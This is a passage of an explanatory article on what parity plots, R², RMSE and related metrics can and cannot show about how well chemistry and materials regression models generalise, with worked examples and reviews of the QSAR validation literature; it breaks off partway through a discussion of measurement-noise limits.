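# What predicted-versus-actual plots and R² can show about a regression model's generalisation

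## The plot, the numbers and the claim they are used to support

A regression model, or regressor, predicts a number, such as the melting point of a compound or the price of a house, rather than a category. Researchers fit it to examples whose answers they know, then have to persuade readers that it will work on examples whose answers nobody knows yet. In chemistry, materials science and neighbouring fields, the evidence is usually a scatter plot of predicted against actual values with a few summary numbers beside it, most often R² and the root mean squared error (RMSE).

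In *A Machine Learning Pipeline for Molecular Property Prediction using ChemXploreML*, Marimuthu and McGuire (2025) trained models to predict melting points. They started with 7,476 organic compounds whose measured melting points are listed in the CRC Handbook of Chemistry and Physics, a standard reference work. In the more accurate of their two set-ups, software converted each molecule's structure into 300 numbers, which served as the model's inputs. An automatic filter then removed compounds whose data looked unreliable, leaving 6,167. They fitted four kinds of model to these, each built from many decision trees. The best two tied, with an R² of 0.86, an RMSE of 36 °C and a mean absolute error of 28 °C. The value of these figures depends on which compounds were included and how the figures were calculated.

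### The data and the plot

Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*, distinguish three sets of data. The training set is used to fit the model, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set to estimate the error of the model finally chosen. The test set must have played no part in either the fitting or the choosing. A validation set gives a poor estimate of the chosen model's error, because the best of many candidates will tend to be one that happened to fit those particular points well.

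When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They split the data into parts, commonly five, and predict each part with a model fitted to the others, so that every compound is predicted by a model fitted without it. Marimuthu and McGuire used five-fold cross-validation both to tune their models and to compute the scores they report, so it took the place of both a validation set and a test set.

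The scatter plot is known as a parity plot. Alexander and colleagues call it "a fixture" of model validation in their field. Each point is one compound, commonly with the actual value on the horizontal axis and the predicted value on the vertical axis (some papers swap them). A diagonal line marks where the points would fall if every prediction were exact. With that layout, the vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the error. A compound that melts at 100 °C but is predicted to melt at 136 °C sits 36 degrees above the line. In Marimuthu and McGuire's figure, the training compounds are blue, the test compounds are orange and the diagonal is black. Another orange line is fitted through the test points.

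### Four summaries of the same errors

Write yᵢ for the actual value of point i, ŷᵢ for its prediction, ȳ for the mean of the actual values and n for the number of points. Then:

mean error = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The mean error keeps the signs, so it measures overall offset: a positive value means that the model predicts too high on average. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and gives the average size of an error. RMSE also gives a typical size, but squaring gives large errors more weight. All three are in the units of the target, degrees in the melting-point case, while R² has no units. (Some authors write R² for the square of Pearson's correlation between predicted and actual values, a different quantity, which ignores constant offsets and wrong scale.)

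Five points are enough to see how the formulas behave. Their actual values have a mean of 6.

| Actual | Predicted | Error | Squared error | Squared distance of actual value from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 16 |
| Sum | | 0 | 2 | 40 |

The mean error is 0/5, or 0. The MAE is 2/5, or 0.4. The RMSE is the square root of 2/5, about 0.63. R² is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95.

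The model overpredicts the lowest value and underpredicts the highest, even though most readers would consider an R² of 0.95 with no overall offset a very good result. This makes it unreliable for finding extreme cases. The two errors cancel in the mean error, and they barely lower R² because both are small relative to the spread of the data. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) warn in general terms in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* that a strong R² can coexist with structured errors. A parity plot can reveal the structure seen here, in which predictions are pulled towards the mean.

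The gap between MAE and RMSE reflects how unevenly the error is spread across the predictions. If each of the five predictions had been wrong by 0.4, both measures would be 0.4. The RMSE is higher here because two points account for all the error. Liu and colleagues found the same effect on a standard set of Californian house prices, where the MAE was 0.33 and the RMSE was 0.51 because the model made very large errors on a few very expensive homes.

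### What R² compares the model with

The denominator of R² is the sum of squared errors that would result from predicting the mean, 6, for all five points. R² therefore compares the model with a baseline that ignores the inputs and always predicts the mean. This baseline scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a score of 0.95 means that the model's total squared error is 5% of the baseline's.

R² measures the proportional reduction in squared error, not in typical error. Always guessing 6 gives an RMSE of √8, about 2.83, and the model's 0.63 is 22% of that, not 5%. In general, R² = 1 − (RMSE/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the actual values. For the melting points, an R² of 0.86 and an RMSE of 36 °C imply a standard deviation of roughly 96 °C, so the model cuts the typical error from about 96 °C to 36 °C. This is a real gain, but it is a reduction of a little over 60%, not 86%.

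The meaning of R² is easily lost when results are retold. Marimuthu and McGuire's highest R² was 0.93, for critical temperature (the temperature above which a substance can no longer exist as a distinct liquid). MIT News' *New machine-learning application to help researchers predict chemical properties* reported this as "high accuracy scores of up to 93 percent". A reader could reasonably take that to mean that 93% of the predictions were right, or that they were off by 7%, but R² measures neither. The RMSE for critical temperature was 32 kelvins.

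R² can also be negative, because a model's squared errors on test data can add up to more than those from always guessing the mean. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*. Chemists who heat two powders together to make a new solid often choose the temperature by Tammann's rule, which places the start of the reaction at two thirds of the lower melting point. Walters and colleagues tested the rule on 26 reactions with measured starting temperatures, along with two of their own models that had not been trained on those pairs of powders.

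| Predictor | MAE (°C) | RMSE (°C) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammann's rule | 131 | 152 | −0.59 |
| Model with 3 inputs | 88 | 101 | 0.30 |
| Model with 32 inputs | 84 | 122 | −0.02 |

The same backwards calculation gives a standard deviation of about 121 °C for the 26 measured temperatures. Guessing their mean every time would therefore have given an RMSE about 30 °C lower than Tammann's rule and about the same as the model with 32 inputs. In the table, the two models rank in opposite orders by MAE and RMSE. The larger model's errors are slightly smaller on average but more uneven, which raises its RMSE. With only 26 reactions, its 4 °C advantage in MAE means little, because Walters and colleagues put the uncertainty on that difference at −35 to +33 °C.

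This comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because the mean in the formula is that of the test points, which nobody knows beforehand. A constant guess based on earlier data will usually score a little below zero. In *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026), a benchmark on carbon monoxide measurements, a mean baseline of this kind scored −0.028 on 1,102 test observations. An R² just under zero is therefore typical of an uninformative predictor, whereas −0.59 indicates one that is actively misleading about the size of the target.

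### Similar cases and different ones

All of these numbers describe the points they were calculated from. Predictions for other points may be interpolation, inside the region that the training data cover, or extrapolation, outside it. Suppose a model predicts melting points from the number of carbon atoms in a molecule, and its training molecules have between 5 and 20. A prediction for 12 carbons is interpolation, and one for 40 is extrapolation. But a point between the extremes may not be covered. If no training molecule had between 9 and 15 carbons, the model would have no training data near 12. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) therefore ties interpolation to regions where training data are sufficiently dense.

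The other pair of terms describes where a whole set of cases comes from. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, with roughly the same kinds of molecule in the same proportions, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Out-of-distribution data do not always require extrapolation. A test set made up only of molecules with 18 to 20 carbons is out-of-distribution, although the model could handle every one of them by interpolation. In-distribution data can also require extrapolation, because a large enough new sample from the original source will sooner or later include a molecule with 23 carbons. Engelke and colleagues are mainly interested in rare extremes of this sort.

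With many inputs, the natural generalisation of "between the smallest and the largest" is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new points almost never fall inside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for the idealised case of points spread evenly through a ball, in which a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d for d dimensions. For 100 dimensions that is about ten trillion points, whereas the melting-point models had 300 inputs and some 6,000 compounds. By this definition practically every prediction is extrapolation, including the accurate ones, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition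 is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, describe the usual alternative, which is to estimate how dense the training data are near a new point. The result depends on which numbers one uses to describe a molecule, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a compound is new.

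### From the diagonal to a claim about new cases

The argument that a parity plot usually supports runs as follows:

1. The points lie near the diagonal.
2. So the model's errors on these points are small.
3. So its errors on new points of the same kind will be small.
4. So its errors on points of a different kind will be small.

A reader who infers small errors from points near the diagonal assumes that the plot includes all the relevant points and that they are close enough for the model's purpose. Readers judge distance relative to the length of the axis, so an error of 36 °C looks small on an axis spanning several hundred degrees. Whether it is small enough depends on what a chemist needs the melting point for.

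Generalising from these points to new ones of the same kind assumes much more. The points must have played no part in fitting or choosing the model, there must be enough of them, and the new cases must arise in the same way as the old. Engelke and colleagues note that mathematical guarantees for machine-learning methods typically require identical training and test distributions. Chemical data seldom fully meet this condition. Alexander and colleagues observe that cross-validation tends to be overoptimistic because the molecules in a data set are not usually a random sample of the molecules of interest.

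*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design* (2026) gives R² values between 0.89 and 0.97 for six properties on a test set of 59, and reports "strong agreement along the diagonal". It also reports that R² was only 0.05 to 0.10 higher on training data than on validation data, and cites this as confirmation of "good generalization without overfitting". The validation scores come from cross-validation within one data set, so they measure generalisation to more alloys like those in it. *ZEBRA-Prop* (Yamamoto, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), which predicts properties of crystals from written descriptions, tabulates MAE and R² averaged over five test folds and puts the parity plots in a supplement. On its own set of about 2,200 materials, R² was 0.969 for formation energy (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements) and 0.894 for band gap, an electronic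 property. The abstract says that the method "supports accelerated materials discovery". Those scores are relevant evidence if a newly discovered material is closely related to a known crystal, but it may be quite unlike anything in the database.

For compounds unlike those in the training set, the argument needs its last step, which assumes that the pattern the model has learned continues where it had no data. There is little reason to expect this of flexible models. Engelke and colleagues point out that methods such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, which is a strength where data are plentiful but leads to arbitrary behaviour where they are missing. The plot can't be used to check the assumption, because its axes show only the actual and predicted values, not how much a compound resembles the training compounds. A close relative of a training compound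 and a member of a new chemical family can appear at the same point on the diagonal.

Marimuthu and McGuire do not claim to have taken this step. Their software includes tools for flagging out-of-distribution compounds, but they leave the use of these tools to future work. Others have built direct tests of it. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark of molecular property prediction, uses test molecules that are out-of-distribution by design. It includes more than 150 parity plots for models ranging from random forests to large neural networks. These plots have the same axes and diagonal as any other parity plot, and they are relevant to this step only because of how the test molecules were chosen.

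## Which points are plotted and which formula gave R²

A parity plot of training data usually looks better than one of test data, so the first thing to find out about a reported result is whether the model was trained on the plotted points. It also matters how the researchers chose the model. If they tried many and plotted the one that did best on the test data, that data influenced the result even though no model was trained on it.

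### Training points

Training R² rises with a model's flexibility, whether or not the model has learned anything useful. In a linear model fitted by least squares, adding an input cannot increase the squared error on the training data, because the fitting procedure can give that input a weight of zero. In practice, even an irrelevant input correlates slightly with the target by chance, which improves the fit. With n compounds and p inputs made of random numbers, training R² averages p/(n − 1). For 21 compounds, that average is 0.2 with four random inputs, 0.5 with ten and 1 with twenty.

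Some models reach an R² of 1 on their training data without any fitting. For example, a nearest-neighbour model that copies the value of the most similar training compound predicts every training value exactly, because each training compound is most similar to itself.

Many papers plot training and test points together in two colours. The training points are usually more numerous and closer to the diagonal, so they dominate the plot, and an R² calculated over both sets is weak evidence of how well the model predicts new compounds.

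### Leave-one-out scores

Much of the evidence on misleading scores comes from QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationships), a field that predicts a compound's biological activity from its structure. Its data sets were often so small that researchers relied on leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one compound at a time. They call the R² of these predictions q² or Q², and many took a value above 0.5 as proof that a model predicts well.

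Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, compared q² with performance on separate test sets for models that predict a compound's activity from its nearest neighbours. They found no correlation between the two scores in any of their data sets. Tropsha (2010), in *Best practices for developing predictive QSAR models*, summarises the result by noting that only a small fraction of the models with q² above 0.6 also reached 0.6 on test compounds. Golbraikh and Tropsha concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for a predictive model.

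One reason is that leaving out a single compound barely changes the training data. According to *On Two Novel Parameters for Validation of Predictive QSAR Models*, each round removes only 1/N of the compounds, so q² approaches the training R² as N grows. The omitted compound is even easier to predict if it has a near-duplicate in the set. But the larger problem is usually the search that came before.

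Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, measured the effect of searching many models for the best fit, using 31 compounds tested against parasitic worms. The 53 candidate variables allowed 317,682 linear models with up to four variables. Kubinyi drew 21 compounds at random, found the best-fitting model, used it to predict the other ten, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 75% of the best-fitting models had a leave-one-out R² (q²) above 0.6. Only 1.6% had an R² above 0.6 on the ten test compounds, and more than half predicted them no better than a constant guess. Leave-one-out refits the weights without the omitted compound, but that compound was already used to choose the variables, so its prediction is not independent.

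When Kubinyi shuffled the activities of all 31 compounds and repeated the search, the best model almost never fitted as well as the best model for the real data. The data therefore contained a real relationship, but the best-fitting models still failed to predict.

Some researchers in the field doubt that a separate test set is the answer. Héberger, Rácz and Bajusz (2017), in *Which performance parameters are best suited to assess the predictive ability*, quote an earlier verdict that small hold-out samples are "all but worthless". They re-examined 22 published models, fitted to 43 peptides and tested on 11, and ranked them by six scores, which were R² and RMSE for each of the fit, the leave-one-out predictions and the test set. The test-set rankings agreed least with the average of all six. This is weaker evidence against test sets than it seems, because four of the six scores came from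 the training peptides and moved the average towards their own rankings. But the worry about small test sets is justified. In another of Kubinyi's examples, with 31 steroids, one split into training and test sets gave a q² of 0.73 and a test R² of 0.48, while another gave a q² of 0.45 and a test R² of 0.91. The main difference was whether a single unusual steroid was in the test set or the training set.

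Baumann and Baumann (2014), in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, recommend double or nested cross-validation, which avoids both problems. It sets some compounds aside, runs the entire search by cross-validation on the rest, and scores the chosen model on the compounds set aside. It repeats this for many different divisions and averages the errors. The average error describes the whole procedure, including the search, rather than one particular model. Marimuthu and McGuire's melting-point scores did not come from a nested procedure, so they are in principle slightly optimistic, though with thousands of compounds the effect is probably small.

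### The best of many models on one test set

Scoring 100 models on a test set and reporting the best one turns the test set into a validation set. Suppose all 100 are useless, with predictions unrelated to the actual values or to each other, and there are ten test compounds. If the values are normally distributed, each model has a 1% chance of a positive correlation whose square exceeds 0.51. The chance that at least one model exceeds this threshold is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 100 test compounds, the threshold for the same 1% chance is only about 0.05.

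*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, states that if researchers fix k models before looking at n test points, the largest gap they should expect between test error and true error grows roughly as √(log k / n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 therefore multiplies the gap by √3, about 1.7, which a test set three times as large would offset. The guarantee is exponentially worse in k if researchers look at each score before designing the next model, because each score reveals a little about the test labels.

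Large public benchmarks have held up better than this worst case suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Scores dropped, but models that did better on the old test images also did better on the new ones, so there was little sign of overfitting from reuse. The original test sets contain 10,000 images or more, so this result offers little reassurance about a test set of ten compounds. The usual explanation for the result is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this protection can weaken when "best" can be defined in many ways, and a regression paper can define it by at least three metrics, R², RMSE and MAE.

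Authors can overuse a test set without noticing. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites the official example code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. The code scores the model on held-out data after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop training, but an author who reports the best score as the test result has used the test set to choose among as many models as there were passes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets in reserve and treating each one as a validation set once it has been used.

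### R² and squared correlation

Even with an untouched test set, "R²" can refer to several formulas. In *Cautionary Note about R²* (1985), the statistician Tarald Kvålseth reviewed eight of them and recommended the one given earlier. The main formulas give the same value for an ordinary linear regression with a constant term scored on its training data, but they generally give different values on test data.

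The most common substitute is the squared correlation, r². With m for the mean of the predictions,

r² = [Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m)]² / [Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷᵢ − m)²]

It measures how close the points lie to some straight line, whereas R² measures how close they lie to the diagonal. If s is the standard deviation of the actual values and sₚ that of the predictions, a little algebra connects the two:

R² = r² − (sₚ/s − r)² − (mean error/s)²

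Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so R² is never higher than r². The first term penalises predictions that are too spread out or too bunched, and the second penalises a constant offset.

Alexander and colleagues give an extreme example, in which every prediction is exactly 85% of the observed value. The points form a perfect straight line, so r² is 1, but R² is −1.28, and the RMSE is 1.3 although the observed values span only 2.5. These figures imply that the observed values average about 8.6, with a standard deviation of 0.86, so predictions that are 15% too low are off by about one and a half standard deviations. In the formula above, the offset lowers R² by 2.26, and the wrong scale lowers it by only 0.02.

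Spreadsheet programs print r² when a user adds an ordinary trendline to a parity plot, which is one way that papers come to report r² in place of R². The slope and height of that line are fitted to the test answers, so r² in effect scores the model after a correction that nobody could have made before seeing those answers. If r² is much higher than R², the model has a systematic error. An author can try to remove it with a correction fitted to validation data, then score the corrected model on the test set.

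### When ranking is enough

Some users don't need accurate values. A chemist who can afford to make only twenty of a thousand candidate molecules mainly needs the best ones ranked near the top, and a constant offset in the predictions doesn't change the ranking.

Alexander and colleagues illustrate this with the melting points of ionic liquids, salts that melt at unusually low temperatures. Their neural network, tested on 154 compounds, tended to predict low melting points too low and high ones too high. R² was 0.17, which would normally count as a failure, but the squared correlation was 0.47. They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value by its position in the list:

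ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here dᵢ is the difference between compound i's positions in the actual and predicted orders (assuming no ties). A value of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The value for the ionic liquids was 0.66, high enough to help pick out the compounds with the lowest or highest melting points.

Alexander and colleagues suggest reporting r² beside R² in such cases, under the name "squared test set correlation". Spearman's coefficient is often the better choice, because it does not require a straight-line relationship and it keeps its sign. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that ranks every compound in reverse order can have an r² of 1. Neither r² nor Spearman's coefficient is enough when the decision depends on a fixed limit, such as whether a salt is liquid at room temperature.

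### Lines through the origin

Because a high r² can accompany a poor fit, Golbraikh and Tropsha proposed extra conditions based on a line forced through the origin. *Insights into the Structural Requirements of Potent Brassinosteroids as Vegetable Growth Promoters*, one of many papers to adopt them, lists the thresholds: q² above 0.5, r² above 0.6, a through-origin R² within 10% of r², and a through-origin slope between 0.85 and 1.15. The predictions that were 85% of the observed values meet the test-set conditions despite their R² of −1.28. Even a slope as close to 1 as 0.85 produces a large offset when the values are far from zero.

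The through-origin R² also depends on which variable is on which axis. Tropsha shows one set of predictions with an r² of 0.98. Its through-origin R² is −3.38 with the predicted values on the horizontal axis and 0.52 with the observed values there. Swapping the axes doesn't change r² or the R² calculated directly from the errors.

Software adds a further complication. When a user removes the constant term from a regression, the statistical language R and at least some versions of Excel switch, without warning, to a different formula:

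R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ yᵢ²

The baseline is now a guess of zero for every point, which is easy to beat if the values are far from zero. *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, a guide to the kvr2 software package for comparing Kvålseth's definitions, gives an example with ten data points, in which the target falls from 180 to 145 as the input rises from 110 to 200. A line forced through the origin has to slope upwards, which is the wrong direction. Its R² against the mean is −8.22, but R's built-in summary would give 0.93. The squared correlation is still high, at 0.90, because squaring removes the minus sign. On six points from Kvålseth's own article, a line through the origin has an R² from 0.97 to an impossible 1.08, depending on the definition.

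### Which mean goes in the denominator

QSAR papers use at least three versions of R² for test data, often under the name Q²:

Q²F1 = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_train)²

Q²F2 = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ_test)²

Q²F3 = 1 − [Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n_test] / [Σ_train (yᵢ − ȳ_train)² / n_train]

All the sums run over the test compounds except the one marked "train". Q²F2 is R² as defined earlier, and Q²F1 replaces the test mean with the training mean. This increases the denominator by n_test(ȳ_test − ȳ_train)², so Q²F1 is always at least as high as Q²F2. The gap matters most when the test data are unlike the training data. If the test mean is two test-set standard deviations above the training mean, a model whose RMSE equals one test-set standard deviation has a Q²F2 of 0 and a Q²F1 of 0.8.

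Either the training mean or the test mean can be justified as the baseline. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R2*, use the training mean, which is the only one of the two known when a model is in real use. By that standard, the 0.8 correctly reflects the model's ability to predict that the new values are higher. Alexander and colleagues prefer the test mean because it is simpler and gives the lower score. For a claim about new kinds of compound, the test mean is safer, since a model can score highly against the training mean just by learning that one group has higher values than another.

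The choice of formula can matter even in an ordinary paper. *Molecular docking and QSAR studies for modeling the antimalarial activity* reports an r² of 0.74 and a Q²F1 of 0.68 for the same eight test predictions from a linear model. Recalculating from the printed values reproduces the r² of 0.74, and using the test mean instead of the training mean in the Q²F1 formula gives 0.61.

Q²F3 takes its denominator from the training set, so the spread of the test values has no effect on it. In *Beware of Unreliable Q2!* (2016), Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni compared it with other measures and found that only Q²F3 satisfied all their theoretical conditions. Two years later, they and another colleague published a caution about it, *On the Misleading Use of QF32 for QSAR Model Comparison* (2018). It follows from the formula that two models with identical test errors get different scores if their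 training sets have different spreads, which can make comparisons misleading. In simulations by Chirico, Papa and Gramatica, in *Externally Predictive QSAR Models*, one kind of distorted scale gave 0.60 by Q²F1 and Q²F2 but 0.39 by Q²F3, while another gave 0.42 by the first two and 0.60 by Q²F3. Whether a model reached the customary pass mark of 0.6 would therefore depend on the formula. Chirico and colleagues advise always looking at the scatter plot and reporting the RMSE as well.

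The labels are also unreliable. Chirico and colleagues credit Q²F1 to Shi and Q²F2 to Schüürmann, while Héberger and colleagues do the reverse, so authors should print the formula they used.

### Pooled and averaged folds

With cross-validation, researchers can pool the predictions from all folds and calculate a single R², or calculate R² in each fold and average the results. Suppose that one fold contains actual values of 2 and 4, another contains 8 and 10, and every prediction is off by 1. In each fold, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations from the fold's mean also add up to 2, so the average R² is 0. When the folds are pooled, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 40, so R² is 0.9. The pooled R² is higher, even though the predictions are the same, because the pooled actual values cover a wider range.

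Random folds are rarely so lopsided, but small ones can be. In simulations, Hawinkel and colleagues found that pooling gave an unbiased estimate, while averaging R² values calculated with each fold's own mean gave scores that were far too low in small samples and still somewhat low with 100 observations. Averaging is impossible with leave-one-out, because each fold is a single point and has no spread. Yamamoto and colleagues averaged over five folds of roughly 440 materials each, so the difference should be slight. If each fold is a separate chemical family, the average instead measures how well the model predicts differences within a family.

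An R² estimated from a small sample is still imprecise after pooling. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted the number of seeds on 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes and obtained an R² of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.82.

### What the caption has to state

Experienced authors get this wrong too. Avdeef (2020), in *Do you know your r2?*, admits that the statistics in some of his own recent papers on drug solubility were unclear, and notes that programs also differ in how they define RMSE. A caption that leaves no doubt, for an invented melting-point model, might read:

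> The plot shows predicted (vertical) against measured melting point for 400 test compounds, a random fifth of the data, set aside before any fitting. The model was the best of 24 by five-fold cross-validation on the other 1,600 compounds, and the only one scored on the test set. R² is 0.71, calculated as one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the test mean. The squared correlation is 0.75, and the RMSE is 49 °C.

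If the points come from cross-validation, the caption should also state whether the model was chosen inside the folds, and whether R² was calculated from the pooled predictions or averaged over the folds. If the model predicts a logarithm, as many do for solubility or drug potency, the caption should give the scale used for R², because converting the predictions back to the original units usually changes its value. A supplementary table of actual and predicted values is better still, because readers can use it to calculate whichever version of R² is missing, as with the eight antimalarial compounds.

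## How to judge whether an R² or an RMSE is good

Even an R² calculated with the right formula on untouched test data can be hard to judge, because it depends on the spread of the test values as well as on the errors. R² equals 1 − RMSE²/s², where s is the standard deviation of the actual test values. With the same RMSE of 1, a model has an R² of 0.96 if s is 5, 0.56 if s is 1.5, and 0 if s is 1.

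### The spread of the test values

Alexander and colleagues show the effect in a plot of black points with an R² of 0.49. They then add red points with the same errors but a wider range of actual values, and R² rises to 0.79. By the formula above, the standard deviation of the actual values must have grown by a little over half. The RMSE stays the same, and the model is no more useful at any point in the range.

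A reader can reverse the calculation to estimate what R² would be for a narrower set of compounds. Marimuthu and McGuire's melting points had a standard deviation of about 96 °C, and the predictions had an RMSE of 36 °C, which gives an R² of 0.86. If the RMSE were the same for compounds with a standard deviation of only 50 °C, which it may not be, R² would be 1 − (36/50)², or 0.48. An R² calculated only on the highest or lowest values is often low because those values also vary less.

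RMSE avoids this problem, but the user has to compare it with the accuracy they need. Alexander and colleagues suggest plus or minus twice the RMSE as an approximate 95% interval for a new prediction, if the model is correct and its errors are normally distributed. A compound with a predicted melting point of 100 °C could then plausibly melt anywhere between 28 and 172 °C. That is accurate enough to rule out some compounds for a process at 300 °C, but not to tell whether a compound is solid at 80 °C.

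A high R² can be of limited help with a specific decision, as *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The band gap of a semiconductor determines which light it can absorb, and simple solar cells work best with a gap of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 electronvolts (eV). Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network to correct band gaps from quantum-mechanical calculations, and the corrected values had an average R² of 0.81 on held-out materials. But of 73 materials with a measured gap in the solar cell range, the corrected values from the less compute-intensive type of calculation placed only 31 inside it. Many misses were to be expected, because the MAE of 0.47 eV was almost as large as the 0.5 eV width of the range.

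Alexander and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the RMSE should be below 10% of the range of the target. For evenly spread values, this means an R² above 0.88, because their standard deviation is the range divided by √12. For normally distributed values, the rule gets more lenient as the test set grows, because a larger sample usually has a wider range. The range is about 5 standard deviations for 100 points and 6.5 for 1,000, so an RMSE of 10% of the range corresponds to an R² of about 0.75 for 100 points and 0.58 for 1,000.

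### Distant points, clusters and logarithms

A single distant point can raise R² even more than a wider range does. Suppose four compounds have actual values of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the model predicts 1, 3, 1 and 3. The predictions are unrelated to the actual values. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 4, so R² is −1. If a fifth compound has an actual value of 22 and the model predicts 22, the squared errors still add up to 8, but the squared deviations add up to 324. R² rises to 0.975, even though the model still can't tell a 1 from a 3.

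The RMSE barely changes, falling from 1.41 to 1.26, but that is 6% of the new range, so the model now also passes the 10% rule. Even if the distant prediction were less accurate, at 15 instead of 22, R² would still be 0.82, although the RMSE would rise to 3.4. When a parity plot has one or two isolated points, the author should also give R² without them.

Separate clusters cause the same problem with any number of points. Suppose that half the compounds have values around 2 and half around 8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model that predicts each compound's group mean has an MSE of 1. The overall variance is 1 + 3², or 10, so R² is 0.9, although it is 0 within each group. The model is useful if chemists need to know which group a compound belongs to, but not if they already know the group and want the best compound in it.

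Logarithmic axes can make large errors look small. Solubility varies so much between compounds that researchers usually model its logarithm, so a difference of 1 on the axis is a tenfold difference in solubility. Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, list a large public solubility dataset that spans 15.3 log units. The best model they found for it had an MAE of 0.76. An error of that size covers only 5% of the axis, but the predicted solubility is off by a factor of nearly six.

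Going back to the original units creates a different problem, because a few very large values then account for most of the variance. Suppose the actual values are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the model predicts 10, 1, 1,000, 100 and 10,000. Four of the five predictions are wrong by a factor of ten, yet R² is 0.98 in the original units, compared with 0.60 on the logarithms.

RMSE gives large errors more weight, so a single one can dominate it. If 99 melting points are wrong by 10 °C and one is wrong by 300 °C, the RMSE is 32 °C and the MAE is 13 °C. The 300 °C error accounts for 90% of the squared error. It may come from a typing mistake in the database or from a kind of molecule that the model handles badly, and the author has to look at the compound to find out. In *R²*, a note for earth scientists, Martin recommends adding the MAE and always plotting the data.

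### The ceiling set by measurement noise

Laboratory measurements contain random error, so a model that predicted every true value exactly would still disagree with the measured ones. If the noise has variance σ², the MSE of this perfect model is σ² on average, and the highest R² to expect is

R²max = 1 − σ² / s²

where s² is the variance of the measured values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the measured values have one of 1, R² can't be expected to exceed 0.75. An R² of 0.70 would be an excellent result here, but it would leave much room for improvement on a data set with a ceiling of 0.99.

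Crusius and colleagues estimated such limits for nine data sets by adding random noise to the published values and scoring the noisy copies as if they were predictions. They call the limit for a perfect model the maximum bound. For their realistic bound, they assume that the model also makes errors that are independent of the noise and equally large, which doubles the MSE. In the example above, this would lower the limit from 0.75 to 0.50. Six of the nine data sets are listed below.

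| Target | Metric | Maximum bound | Realistic bound | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability of ring-shaped molecules | R² | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Reaction yield | R² | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Permeability of intestinal cells | MAE (log units) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Solubility | MAE (log units) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Binding to the enzyme BACE-1 | RMSE (log units) | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
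| Measured band gap | MAE (eV) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The best models for both kinds of permeability did better than a perfect model should. Crusius and colleagues suggest that such models may be fitting noise. Fitting noise would explain a high score on training data, but a model can't predict the random noise in a test measurement unless something links that noise to the training data. For example, the same measurement might appear in both sets, or one laboratory's values might all be slightly too high. Close relatives of the test compounds in the training set don't create such a link, because they make the true values easier to predict but not the noise. The noise estimate might instead be too high, a possibility Crusius and colleagues accept for the ring-shaped molecules.

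Noise estimates often rest on little data. The usual method uses compounds that someone has measured twice. With m pairs of measurements a and b,

σ² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (2m)

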